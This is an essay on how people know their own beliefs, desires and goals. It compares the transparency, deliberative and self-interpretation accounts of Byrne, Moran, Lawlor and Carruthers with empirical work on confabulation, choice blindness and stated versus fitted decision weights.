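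$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

One rule for working out what you believe is: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Anyone who reasons this way reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. By the time I have reasoned from "There is a coin in my pocket" to "I believe that there is a coin in my pocket", I do believe that there is. The conclusion is true even if the premise is false. Someone who wrongly thinks that it is raining, and infers that she believes it is raining, is still right about her belief. The same inference would not work for other people's beliefs, since I could not conclude that Pam believes there is a coin in my pocket from the fact that there is one.

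Byrne uses this to explain why our access to our own beliefs is both privileged and peculiar. It is privileged because the rule is self-verifying, and peculiar because the rule would be useless for finding out what someone else believes. The explanation is also economical, since anyone who can reason about the world already has everything she needs to use the rule.

Critics object to the inference itself. Matthew Boyle called it "mad", and Edward Mark explains why in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. If I ask why you think you believe it's raining, "Because it's raining" is a hopeless answer. You could instead start from the premise that you have accepted that it's raining, but then you would already know something about your own mind, and the reasoning would be circular. Conlan and colleagues also argue that a belief based on an irrelevant reason may not be knowledge,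 even if it could not easily have been false. This is a serious problem for Byrne's account of knowledge, but less serious for judging whether an agent's self-model is accurate, because the rule gives true answers about belief whether or not they count as knowledge.

### From what is desirable to what one wants

The rule for belief doesn't work for desire. My going to the cinema doesn't settle whether I want to go. Several philosophers have denied that any question about the world could settle it, but Byrne thinks one can. If a companion asks him whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, and hardly at all about his own psychology. He decides that the Indian restaurant is better and says that he wants to go there.

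But people don't simply want whatever is best. Byrne may also want to eat at the sushi bar, and would happily go there if the Indian restaurant were closed. Or he may dislike both cuisines and his companion too, and go to the Indian restaurant only because the man would otherwise be offended and refuse to publish his poetry. Going there is the best option, but he doesn't want to go, as he tells himself while his companion drones on about his golf swing. Byrne therefore settles on a different rule, which starts from what is desirable in the sense of pleasant, excellent and so on:

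> If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

Byrne argues that people can usually apply this rule without already knowing what they desire, because an agent's desires are seldom among the things that make an option desirable. When Byrne wonders whether to join a discussion in the department lounge, he asks himself whether the others will admire his remarks or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in.

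Unlike the rule for belief, this rule is not self-verifying. Byrne imagines himself lying miserably on the sofa on a sunny day. He knows that a bicycle ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, but he has no desire to go. If he followed the rule, he would falsely conclude that he wanted to go. He argues that such cases are unusual and that the rule is reliable in practice, because people mostly want what they think desirable.

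Byrne also thinks that people know when to set the rule aside. The man on the sofa intends to stay there, he cannot both stay there and cycle, and he sees nothing desirable or better about staying. If he wanted to cycle, nothing would stop him, so he concludes that he doesn't want to. Shimamura (2021) argues in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation* that this exception is too narrow. Someone may find it desirable to catch up on Japanese politics this evening but not feel like it, and carry on writing a paper, which he also finds desirable. Because he sees something desirable in what he is doing, Byrne's exception doesn't apply, and by following the rule he would wrongly conclude that he wants to read about politics.

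Lauren Ashwell examines such mismatches in *Knowing Our Desires*. Sometimes people judge something valuable without wanting it. A man believes his dentist that flossing is good for him but feels no inclination to floss. A woman still thinks highly of a hobby that no longer attracts her. Weakening the rule so that anything with some merit counts as desirable would make the problem worse. Burning precious family photographs would keep you warm on a winter's night, but you know you don't want to burn them.

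In other cases people want something without judging it valuable. A man at a party wants another drink although he thinks it would be a bad idea. He knows that he wants it, but Byrne's rule gives him no reason to say so, and Byrne's companion rule, by which people conclude that they do *not* want what is undesirable, gives him a reason to deny it.

Ashwell considers whether people might tell what they want from how desirable a thing *appears* rather than from how desirable they judge it to be. The drink looks attractive to the man at the party even though he knows better. Flossing doesn't look attractive to the dentist's patient, whatever he believes about it. This proposal handles both kinds of mismatch much better, and Byrne later moved towards a similar view.

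Ashwell is not fully satisfied with the proposal that we discover our desires by seeing desirability as a property of the things around us. A thing can appeal to someone without moving them to get it, and some research suggests that liking and motivation depend on different systems in the brain. Ashwell also points out that children of about two and a half already recognise that other people want different things. If children discovered their own desires this way, we would expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same things. She concludes that to know what we want, we have to attend to the push or pull we feel as well as to the object. Shimamura adds that whether something appears desirable *to me* is already a question about my mind, so the proposal may no longer be a way of looking outward.

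If people do often rely on judgements of what is desirable to tell what they want, they should tend to mistakenly credit themselves with desires for things they think well of and overlook desires for things they don't. The charity director, for example, would find far more to say for housing people than for keeping her post. This prediction goes beyond what Byrne and Ashwell claim, and it assumes that the felt pull Ashwell describes is too weak, or too easy to misread, to correct the mistake.

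### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran also thinks that people can answer questions about their attitudes by considering the world, but he explains this by their power to make up their minds. Mark's essay illustrates the idea by contrasting a restaurant diner, who settles what she will eat by choosing from the menu, with a dinner party guest, who has to find out what the host is cooking. Moran thinks a rational person who wonders what she believes is usually like the diner. She answers the question by asking what she should believe, which she settles by considering what is true. Deliberating would be pointless if she had to check afterwards whether her conclusion had become her belief.

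Moran contrasts this with someone who merely accepts a therapist's word. Suppose a woman's therapist tells her that she resents her sister, and the evidence persuades her. She may even know that she resents her sister, but she knows it much as the therapist does. When she considers her sister's conduct, she finds nothing to resent. Moran would say that she is alienated from her own attitude, because her view of the world neither supports it nor gives her a way to express it. On his account, a person should normally be able to endorse an attitude like this, or give it up if she finds no reason for it, rather than only report it.

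Moran makes this claim about desire only where the desire depends on the person's judgement of what is worthwhile, satisfying and so on. He sets aside hunger, fatigue and other desires that simply come over people. Shimamura thinks this leaves out too much. Someone who has just finished a slice of cheesecake may crave another, although he is sure it will make him feel sick. The craving doesn't depend on his judgement, but he knows about it immediately, and his attention is on the cake. Moran needs some other explanation of how the person knows about the craving.

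Even desires that ought to depend on judgement don't always do so. Moran describes this dependence as both a normal expectation and a rational demand, and people can fail to meet a demand. The woman who finds nothing to resent in her sister *should* stop resenting her, but her resentment may survive the discovery. If she then relied only on her view of her sister, she would sincerely deny the resentment, and her therapist would understand her feelings better than she did.

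### New answers and old attitudes

Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised a different objection to the transparency method, which Brie Gertler has developed. Suppose someone who has never thought much about international politics hears Evans's question. She considers the state of the world, concludes that a third world war is likely, and reports that she believes it. Her report is true, but a minute earlier she may have had no view, or even the opposite one. The question was about what she believed when she heard it, and she answered with a belief she formed while thinking about it.

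She can't avoid this by resolving to report only what she already thought. To tell an old conclusion from a new one, she would already need to know what she had concluded, which is what she was using the method to find out. Defenders can reply that they only wanted to explain how people can know their own minds in a way that no one else can, and that knowledge of a new belief is still self-knowledge. That may save the method as an account of one kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to discover what has been guiding her up to now.

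Byrne admits that his answer about the restaurants may create the desire he reports. But when he has wanted to go to the Indian restaurant for some time, he says, he often thinks of it as the best option and infers from this that he wants to go. People may well recover desires this way if they formed them by comparing options, but the method can't recover desires formed without any comparison.

Forming a new attitude need not remove an old one. Suppose a man wonders whether he wants to win his endless arguments with his brother. He sees nothing worthwhile in winning and decides that he only wants a peaceful evening. He sincerely forms that wish and reports it correctly, but at dinner he goes on correcting everything his brother says. He had learned of the wish he had just formed, but winning remained a goal he acted on. Mark draws a related distinction for belief. He thinks the transparency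 method can reveal beliefs understood as commitments but fails completely for beliefs understood as dispositions. If desires are dispositions, as the most widely held theory of them claims, then a person could know what she is committed to wanting without knowing what she is disposed to pursue.

### Means that nobody deliberated about

These arguments mostly concern a belief or desire that someone has asked about. Neither Byrne nor Moran extends them to means that an agent never deliberated about, so any conclusion about such means is an inference from these views. Suppose a freelance translator answers one agency's messages within minutes, whatever she is doing, and keeps her Fridays free in case it sends her work. The agency provides most of her income, but she never decided to treat it differently from her other clients. The habit grew over several years and is now an instrumental directive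 that protects that income.

If a friend asks whether she wants to keep the agency as a client, Byrne's rule tells her to consider whether keeping it would be desirable. She may think of its dull texts and low rates and conclude that she doesn't want to, yet answer its next message within minutes. Or she may think of her rent and conclude that she does. That answer is true, but she may have formed the desire on the spot. She could give the same answer without noticing that the agency has been determining how she spends her Fridays.

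Moran's account doesn't explain any better how she could discover the habit. Moran holds that she can know an attitude by considering her reasons for it, because a rational person's attitudes depend on those reasons. Her habit didn't come from a judgement about reasons, so a new judgement need not change it. When she asks herself whether quick replies are worthwhile, she learns what would justify them, which may be quite different from what keeps her sending them. She also has to ask the question, and she has little reason to while the habit serves her well.

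A defender of self-transparency could reply that the translator's habit is not really a desire. Parrott, for example, limits his account to attitudes that respond to a person's judgements. This is a reasonable way to protect the claim that rational agents can know their desires, but it narrows the claim considerably, because rationality would then not require an agent to know about much of what it reliably does to secure its means. To find out about her habit, the translator would probably have to notice the empty Fridays and ask what explains them. Krista Lawlor and Peter Carruthers think people learn about many of their desires in a similar way.

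## Knowing one's goals by interpreting oneself

When the translator asks what explains her empty Fridays, she studies herself much as a friend might. Gilbert Ryle thought that people generally learn about themselves this way. In a 1949 passage that Byrne quotes in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ryle claimed that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". People usually have more evidence about themselves, because they are always there to observe what they do, but Ryle thought that some things are easier to find out about someone else.

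Some philosophers, developing an idea of Ryle's, hold that people know many of their attitudes by *self-interpretation*, which means working them out from their own behaviour, feelings and inner speech. Behaviour alone would not be enough evidence. A man may have to review his conduct to discover that he is vain, but he doesn't have to watch himself to know that he is thinking about the weather. Ryle's explanation was that the man talks to himself silently and overhears this inner speech, which is evidence of his thoughts just as his spoken words would be for a listener.

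### Katherine's question

Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) follows one such interpretation in detail. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she is startled to hear the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question, or the answer to something she has been half considering for months. She has to decide whether to have another child, but she also faces the separate question of whether she wants one.

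As Katherine puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance reveals her pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She wonders why she keeps having these thoughts and feelings. A desire for another child would explain them, so she says to herself, "I think I want another."

She now tests this hypothesis. She may feel settled, or find herself answering, "No, that's not it." In that case she can deliberately replay the images and look for details she missed. Perhaps the child she imagines is always just like her son, which suggests that what she really wants is to relive his early years. She can also test the original hypothesis in practice, for instance by keeping the baby clothes for now.

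Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine has identified her desire. The desire explains why these particular images keep coming to her mind, and ascribing it to herself changes what she imagines next. Her envy stops, she starts to look forward to things, and she asks "How might we?" instead of "Do I want this?" Neither sign is conclusive, because some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it.

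Katherine asks what is causing her thoughts, whereas the transparency method would have her ask what would make another child desirable. This makes her method better suited to finding operative goals. The charity director would think about her clients if she considered what could be said for a merger, but she might think about her job if she asked why she kept picturing her empty office. The method also has some experimental support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that people can detect motives they were not conscious of by vividly imagining a future situation and noticing how it would make them feel.

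Katherine's answer might create the desire it reports. Charles Taylor held that how people understand their emotions, and the desires connected to them, partly makes those emotions what they are. Lawlor thinks this sort of view doesn't fit the experience of searching, because Katherine feels that there is already a fact for her to find. That feeling is weak evidence, but her envy and lingering memories came before she had any answer, so something other than that answer must explain them.

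A more serious limitation is that the method works only when a person has promptings to interpret. Lawlor speculates that desires cause vivid images because images hold a person's attention, which makes her more likely to act on the desire. If so, a goal that she already pursues by habit may produce few images, because she can act on it without paying attention to it.

### One system for reading minds

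Lawlor thinks that there are many ways to discover a desire. Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that self-interpretation is almost the only way people know their own judgements, decisions and other such attitudes. People have a mental system for working out what others think and want, which psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers believes that this system evolved for dealing with other people and that people later came to use it on themselves. On his theory, it works in the same way in both cases:

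1. It takes in what the person sees, hears and feels. In her own case, this includes her inner speech and mental images.
2. It interprets this evidence using information about the situation and general principles, such as the principle that people choose what they prefer.
3. It produces a belief about someone's attitude, such as "He is angry with me" or "I have decided to leave".

The system never detects a decision itself. Peters (2013), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, illustrates this with a smoker who says silently, "I'll stop smoking." According to Carruthers, this sentence is not a decision, because it will have no effect unless the smoker has also decided to act on it. He could hear the words, conclude that he had decided to stop, and go on smoking. Carruthers allows that people know their sensations, images and felt desires without interpretation.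 The smoker may therefore know directly that he is craving a cigarette, but not that he intends to quit.

On this theory, people can learn what they believe by hearing what they say. Jordi Fernández objected that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has never done anything that he could interpret as showing this. Carruthers replied that when Fernández is asked about clowns, he retrieves the answer directly from memory, and can then say "I believe there are none" without first having any belief about his belief. He acquires that second belief by hearing himself speak. This process is harmless when people's words come from memory of the facts, but it may mislead them when the words come from tact or habit. If the charity director has told her trustees for years that she acts for her clients, she has also been giving her own mindreading system evidence that she does.

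Carruthers predicts that people will be wrong about their own attitudes whenever they have the kind of evidence that would mislead them about someone else's. He cites, among other findings, studies in which people choose to write an essay against their own opinion and afterwards report an opinion closer to the essay's. Dominic Murphy, who is sympathetic to the theory, objects that these people may really have changed their minds. He thinks psychologists have shown that people often don't know what causes their attitudes, but not that they are wrong about which attitudes they have. Carruthers replies that nobody has explained how such a change of mind would happen.

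Even if Murphy is right, his distinction gives little reason to think that people know their own goals. Which goal the director acted on depends on what caused her behaviour, so someone who is often wrong about the causes of her behaviour will often be wrong about the goals she acts on.

### Why the inference does not feel like one

If people are constantly interpreting themselves, it is odd that they seem simply to know what they think. Carruthers explains this by suggesting that the mindreading system contains two shortcuts:

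- If someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it.
- If someone thinks she is not in a mental state, she is not in it.

These shortcuts save time in understanding other people, who often tell us what they think and want. But when a woman applies them to herself, they imply that she cannot be wrong about what she thinks and wants. If she thinks she wants to leave her job, she concludes from the first shortcut that she does, and there seems to be nothing left to investigate.

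The shortcuts also keep her from checking her interpretation of herself. Suppose a colleague says he would love to help. She may notice his tone and wonder whether he is only being polite, because her mindreading system allows for hidden motives in other people. When she tells herself she would love to help, the system accepts its first interpretation without checking for a hidden motive.

Murphy doubts that people really believe themselves infallible, since they often ask each other "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers answers that people ask this to challenge someone's sincerity, not her self-knowledge. Byrne objects, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that the shortcuts might explain why people think they can't be wrong about their own minds, but not why they would think they know their minds without interpretation. These claims are separate, because a person can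 judge by sight that a ball is red, without interpreting any background information, and still be wrong about its colour. Byrne also doubts that most people have any opinion about whether self-knowledge is interpretive. This weakens Carruthers's attempt to explain away the opposing intuition. If the shortcuts exist, however, a false belief about one's goals will usually feel just like a true one.

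Quassim Cassam, another defender of self-interpretation, holds that knowing one's own values and motives takes cognitive work. He thinks that even recognising a pain can sometimes take effort, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A man may need only a quick interpretation to know that he wants to leave a party. To find out whether he left his last job on principle or out of boredom, he might have to compare it with other jobs he has left and take the less flattering explanation seriously. If Carruthers is right about the shortcuts, people will seldom feel the need to do this work.

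### Does self-interpretation leave people alienated from their goals?

Moran would object that a person who has to infer her own desire is alienated from it. Lawlor replies that Moran confuses what a person wants with what she should want. Katherine can set aside whether another child would be sensible and still ask whether she wants one, and she may need to know the answer before she can decide what to do. This is a good reply. Someone who could observe her goals but never endorse or change them would lack something important, but her beliefs about those goals could still be true.

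Shoemaker suggested that a rational person can tell what she wants from how she would respond if someone offered it to her. Lawlor replies that if someone could offer Katherine another child, Katherine would still have to attend to the thoughts and feelings the offer provoked before she could answer.

### Does it make self-knowledge too much like knowledge of others?

Georges Rey, in a comment on Carruthers, describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle in his head, and a sudden memory of a dispute with a neighbour. The memory would fit resentment, guilt, shame, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between the two properties, but he knows which of these he feels. Rey suggests that mental states carry internal tags, like the extensions on computer files, and that people can read only their own.

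Carruthers replies that people can hear doubt, hope or fear in a friend's voice on the telephone. A man lying awake can draw on his inner speech, as well as images, bodily feelings and slight movements of his face. Carruthers adds that nobody has measured how reliable people are about their thoughts while lying awake. This is true, but it also means he has no evidence that they are unreliable. Rey's confidence doesn't settle the matter either, because the shortcuts Carruthers describes would make Rey confident whether or not he was right.

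Rey says people make mistakes because they sometimes fail to attend to their tags. Carruthers compares this to believing in fairies that disappear whenever anyone looks for them. Carruthers has the stronger argument, because his theory predicts when mistakes will occur, while Rey's has to explain them afterwards. But Rey is right that mistakes under special conditions don't prove that people lack direct access to their attitudes, just as failing to notice an unexpected object doesn't prove that someone can't see.

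Joëlle Proust offers evidence that doing a task can teach people something about themselves that they would not learn by watching others. In a study by Koriat and Ackerman, people memorised pairs of items, spending as long as they liked on each. They correctly judged that they were less likely to remember the pairs that had taken them longest. People who watched someone else do the task assumed the opposite. Yet none of the learners reported using study time as a clue. Carruthers can accommodate this, since he thinks the learners' mindreading systems picked up the clue during the task. Even so, the study shows that people can make good judgements about themselves without knowing what those judgements are based on.

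### Intentions and the patient with two disorders

Peters raises a problem for the view that people learn their intentions by interpreting their own behaviour. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that makes purposeful movements against their will. One woman was having dinner with her parents when, to her dismay, her left hand put some leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grabbed her brother's ice cream. These patients accept that the hand is theirs but deny that they meant to move it. People with another disorder, utilisation behaviour, also do things that the situation doesn't call for, such as brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is in front of them, but they see nothing strange in what they do. If the view is right, it is unclear why the two groups reach such different conclusions about their intentions.

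Peters cites some evidence that people with utilisation behaviour may have a damaged mindreading system. But one patient who had both disorders at once was troubled by what his left hand did and unconcerned about his right. Peters argues that one system cannot be both intact and damaged, and concludes that people must have some other way of knowing their intentions.

Carruthers could answer that the patient's mindreading system was intact but received different feelings or images for each hand. Peters considers this explanation for patients who have only one of the disorders and finds it less plausible than damage to the mindreading system. But the patient with both disorders counts against the damage explanation, which makes Carruthers's possible answer more attractive. A single patient is also not much evidence against a general theory.

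Peters also corrects a piece of Carruthers's evidence. In an experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, magnetic stimulation of the brain influenced which index finger participants lifted. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have decided to lift that finger, but Brasil-Neto and colleagues report only that 80% of them noticed no effect of the stimulation on their responses. In another study, electrical stimulation of a different motor area gave people an urge to move, so the participants in the first experiment may really have wanted to lift the finger they lifted.

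### Using a belief without knowing that one has it

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne also defends his own account of how people know their beliefs against an objection from Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind*. Carruthers argues that unless a person answers the question of whether whales are mammals in inner speech, she needs something like an inner sense to detect her judgement before she can get from "Whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals". Byrne replies that reasoning doesn't require this. Someone who hears a kettle whistling and infers that the water is boiling doesn't first have to detect her belief that the kettle is whistling. If Byrne is right, people have at least one way of knowing their beliefs without interpreting themselves. His account helps less with desires, since he accepts that his rule for desire can give false answers.

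The kettle example also shows that people can use an attitude without knowing that they have it. Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, cites a study in which most of the autistic children failed a standard test of attributing false beliefs to someone. They did as well as other children at drawing conclusions from several premises and at justifying their answers. Peters infers that they could reason with their beliefs and cite them as grounds without fully understanding what a belief is. An agent may use a goal in the same way, as Othello did when he deliberated about Desdemona rather than his own desires.

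### Different mental states, different ways of knowing

Pluralists about self-knowledge hold that people know different mental states in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rival theories are often meant to explain different things. Some mainly concern present experiences, while others concern only beliefs and intentions that a person is committed to. Pluralism gives up the simplicity of a single explanation, which Carruthers counts as an advantage of his own theory, but it fits the variety of ordinary cases better. Lawlor mentions someone who learns what she wanted only when unexpected news disappoints her, and someone who suggests a trip to the beach and discovers from her cool reaction that she doesn't want to go.

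The best way for an agent to identify one of its instrumental goals depends on how it came to have that goal. A man who takes an evening course to qualify for promotion can usually remember deciding to take it, or he can ask himself what the course is good for. Either method will probably give him the right answer, because he chose the course for that reason. The translator never decided to protect the income she gets from the agency, so she has no decision to remember, and self-interpretation suits her case better. She can consider the habits that a friend could observe, and she may also have private evidence, such as a slight unease when a message is waiting. A wish to protect her income would explain both.

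She could then test her explanation as Katherine did, by imagining that another client offers her the same income for less work. If she feels only relief at the thought of dropping the agency, she probably wanted to keep it for the money. If she still feels reluctant, she may have come to value the arrangement for its own sake, or she may doubt that the new client would last. She could tell which by imagining that the new client offers a guaranteed contract, although a real offer would be a better test.

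But she will do none of this unless she sees something to explain. If she already thinks of herself as conscientious and prompt, her quick replies to the agency will not puzzle her unless she notices that her other clients sometimes wait for days.

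## People's explanations compared with the causes of their choices

The translator's quick replies have a cause, even if she never finds them puzzling. Psychologists test how well people explain their own choices by changing one feature of a situation, measuring how much people's choices change, and then asking them why they chose as they did.

People can be wrong about the causes of their choices in several ways, which discussions of the research often don't distinguish. The translator might not realise that the sender's name affects how quickly she answers a message. She might realise it but think the effect is slight when it is large. Or she might correctly describe how she treats every client without knowing that she is trying to protect her income from the agency. The most famous experiments show that people overlook influences on their choices, but someone can overlook an influence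 and still know what she wants.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people, according to a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett that Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani cite in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*.

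When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with smells. They found a similar preference for the rightmost item when they showed 378 people four different nightgowns.

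Nakajima and colleagues list later studies of choices between identical goods, some of which found a preference for the item on the right, some a preference for the middle, and some no preference. Position may therefore have no general effect on shoppers, but Nisbett and Wilson's argument only requires that it affected the people they interviewed.

They also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier also gave some people a useless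 hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not.

### Explanations from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people don't observe what influenced them, they base their explanations on which causes seem plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, they suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of a sensible answer, and checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. An outsider could have given the same answer, and it may well be true.

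Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five details. Some readers learned that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and some expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Nisbett and Bellows worked out the actual effects by comparing readers who had been given a detail with readers who had not. They also asked observers, who never saw the application, how much details of each kind would affect their judgement of someone.

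| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation does not show that someone is aware of what influenced her unless it is more accurate than the one an observer could give from a general description of the situation.

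This is a sensible standard, because it separates introspective access, where a report depends on the state it describes, from good general knowledge. But the study applies it crudely, because each correlation compares averages for only five details and could hide individual readers who knew what had influenced them. A later reanalysis criticised the statistics and found clear evidence that readers did have some access. In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks also cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. They consider Nisbett and Wilson's claim that observers do equally well far too strong.

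### What the shoppers may have known

Newell and Shanks also argue that the shoppers may have explained their choices correctly. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. If a shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one", she would choose the pair on the far right, because all the pairs were the same. She would be right to say that she chose on quality, since her rule concerned quality. Position would matter only because it determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

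They credit this argument to Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, who distinguished the immediate cause of a choice from the more distant causes behind it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument that sceptics have tested people on the psychological causes of a decision process, when we should expect introspection to reveal only the process itself.

Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment in which a position effect arose from ease of reach. Participants in a mock shop took items from shelves that each held four rows of the same product. The experimenters had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly to monitor the participants, which led them to reach with a particular hand. People using their right hand took 62% of their items from the row on the far right, and people using their left hand took 63% from the far left. The stocking shoppers were judging quality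 rather than just picking something up, so reach may not explain their choices.

The defence of the shoppers is convincing, but a shopper who said that her pair had a finer knit was still reporting a false belief, and she didn't know that the order in which she looked at the pairs had helped to produce it. In the terms used for Othello, she gave her motivating reason correctly but missed part of her explanatory reason. The charity director would be in the same position if the threat to her job had biased her reading of a merger proposal.

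The stocking survey was also an unusually hard test because the stockings were identical, so there was no difference in quality to report. Someone who buys the only waterproof coat in a shop because it is raining may have no trouble identifying her reason.

Wilson later accepted a limit of this kind. In a 2002 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the conscious self causes them, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". This concession doesn't help people recognise the cases it covers. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people feel certain of a cause when it is noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. If so, the shopper with the stockings and the shopper with the coat could be equally confident in their explanations.

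### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. Participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been their reason for choosing the other face.

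Researchers call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*. They have replicated it with consumer choices, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes. The explanation can also affect what people want afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that people come to like the swapped option more within seconds of the choice.

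In the original experiment, people had no special difficulty finding reasons for the swapped photographs. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that their explanations for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. People may therefore explain their genuine choices in the same way, by looking at the photograph in front of them and saying what is attractive about it. The similarity doesn't prove this, however, because different methods can produce similar explanations. A man who remembers choosing a face for its smile and a man who has just noticed the smile might say the same thing, but only the first would be reporting what had influenced him.

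People may also register a swap without reporting it, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that this sometimes happens. A participant might have felt that something was odd but doubted herself more than the experimenter. The choices also mattered very little to her. She would certainly notice a swap in a choice as important as whom to marry.

People with surgically divided brains offer a more extreme example. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen.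 He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and when they asked him about the shovel, he explained that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

Gazzaniga also described a patient who stood up after an instruction to walk was shown to his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. This case is closer to a mistake about a goal, because the intention he reported had not made him stand up. He may have wanted the drink by the time he said so, just as the man who asked himself what he wanted formed a wish for a peaceful evening. In that case, he could have been right about his present intention but wrong about why he had stood up.

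These patients show that a person can confabulate fluently when he lacks the relevant information, and that his confabulation can feel to him like an ordinary explanation. But surgery had cut off their speaking hemisphere from that information. People with intact brains may often have it and use it to explain their choices.

### How much each consideration weighed

A person who knows what influenced her may still misjudge how much it did. To measure this, researchers collect many of her judgements and find the weights that fit them best. If a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug to patients described by $n$ cues, such as age and cholesterol level, the usual model is

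$$J = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where $J$ is the predicted judgement, each $x$ is the value of a cue, and each $b$ is the weight that the doctor's past decisions imply. The researchers then compare these fitted weights with the importance the doctor says she gave to each cue.

Early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks report that a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers by Paul Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and fitted weights. The brokers tended to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones.

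Newell and Shanks think that much of the discrepancy comes from the researchers' methods. People usually stated their weights once, after dozens or hundreds of judgements, and they may have confused how important a cue is in general with how much they had used it. Researchers also tend to invent cases in which the cues vary independently, to separate their effects. In real patients, excess weight and high blood pressure often go together, so a doctor might rely on either one. When invented patients have only one, she may switch between the two cues, so each gets a moderate fitted weight even though she calls both very important.

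A study of general practitioners by Clare Harries and colleagues avoided some of these problems. The doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of the weights fitted to doctors' decisions, one her own and 11 from other doctors, and picked the three that looked most like her own. Her own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

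Picking out one's own chart is better evidence of self-knowledge than giving a plausible explanation, because the other charts also came from doctors, and general medical knowledge would not tell a doctor which one was hers. But she may have learned that she is unusually strict about cholesterol by noticing what she prescribes, as a colleague could. The doctors also failed to pick out their own charts about half the time, even with three attempts.

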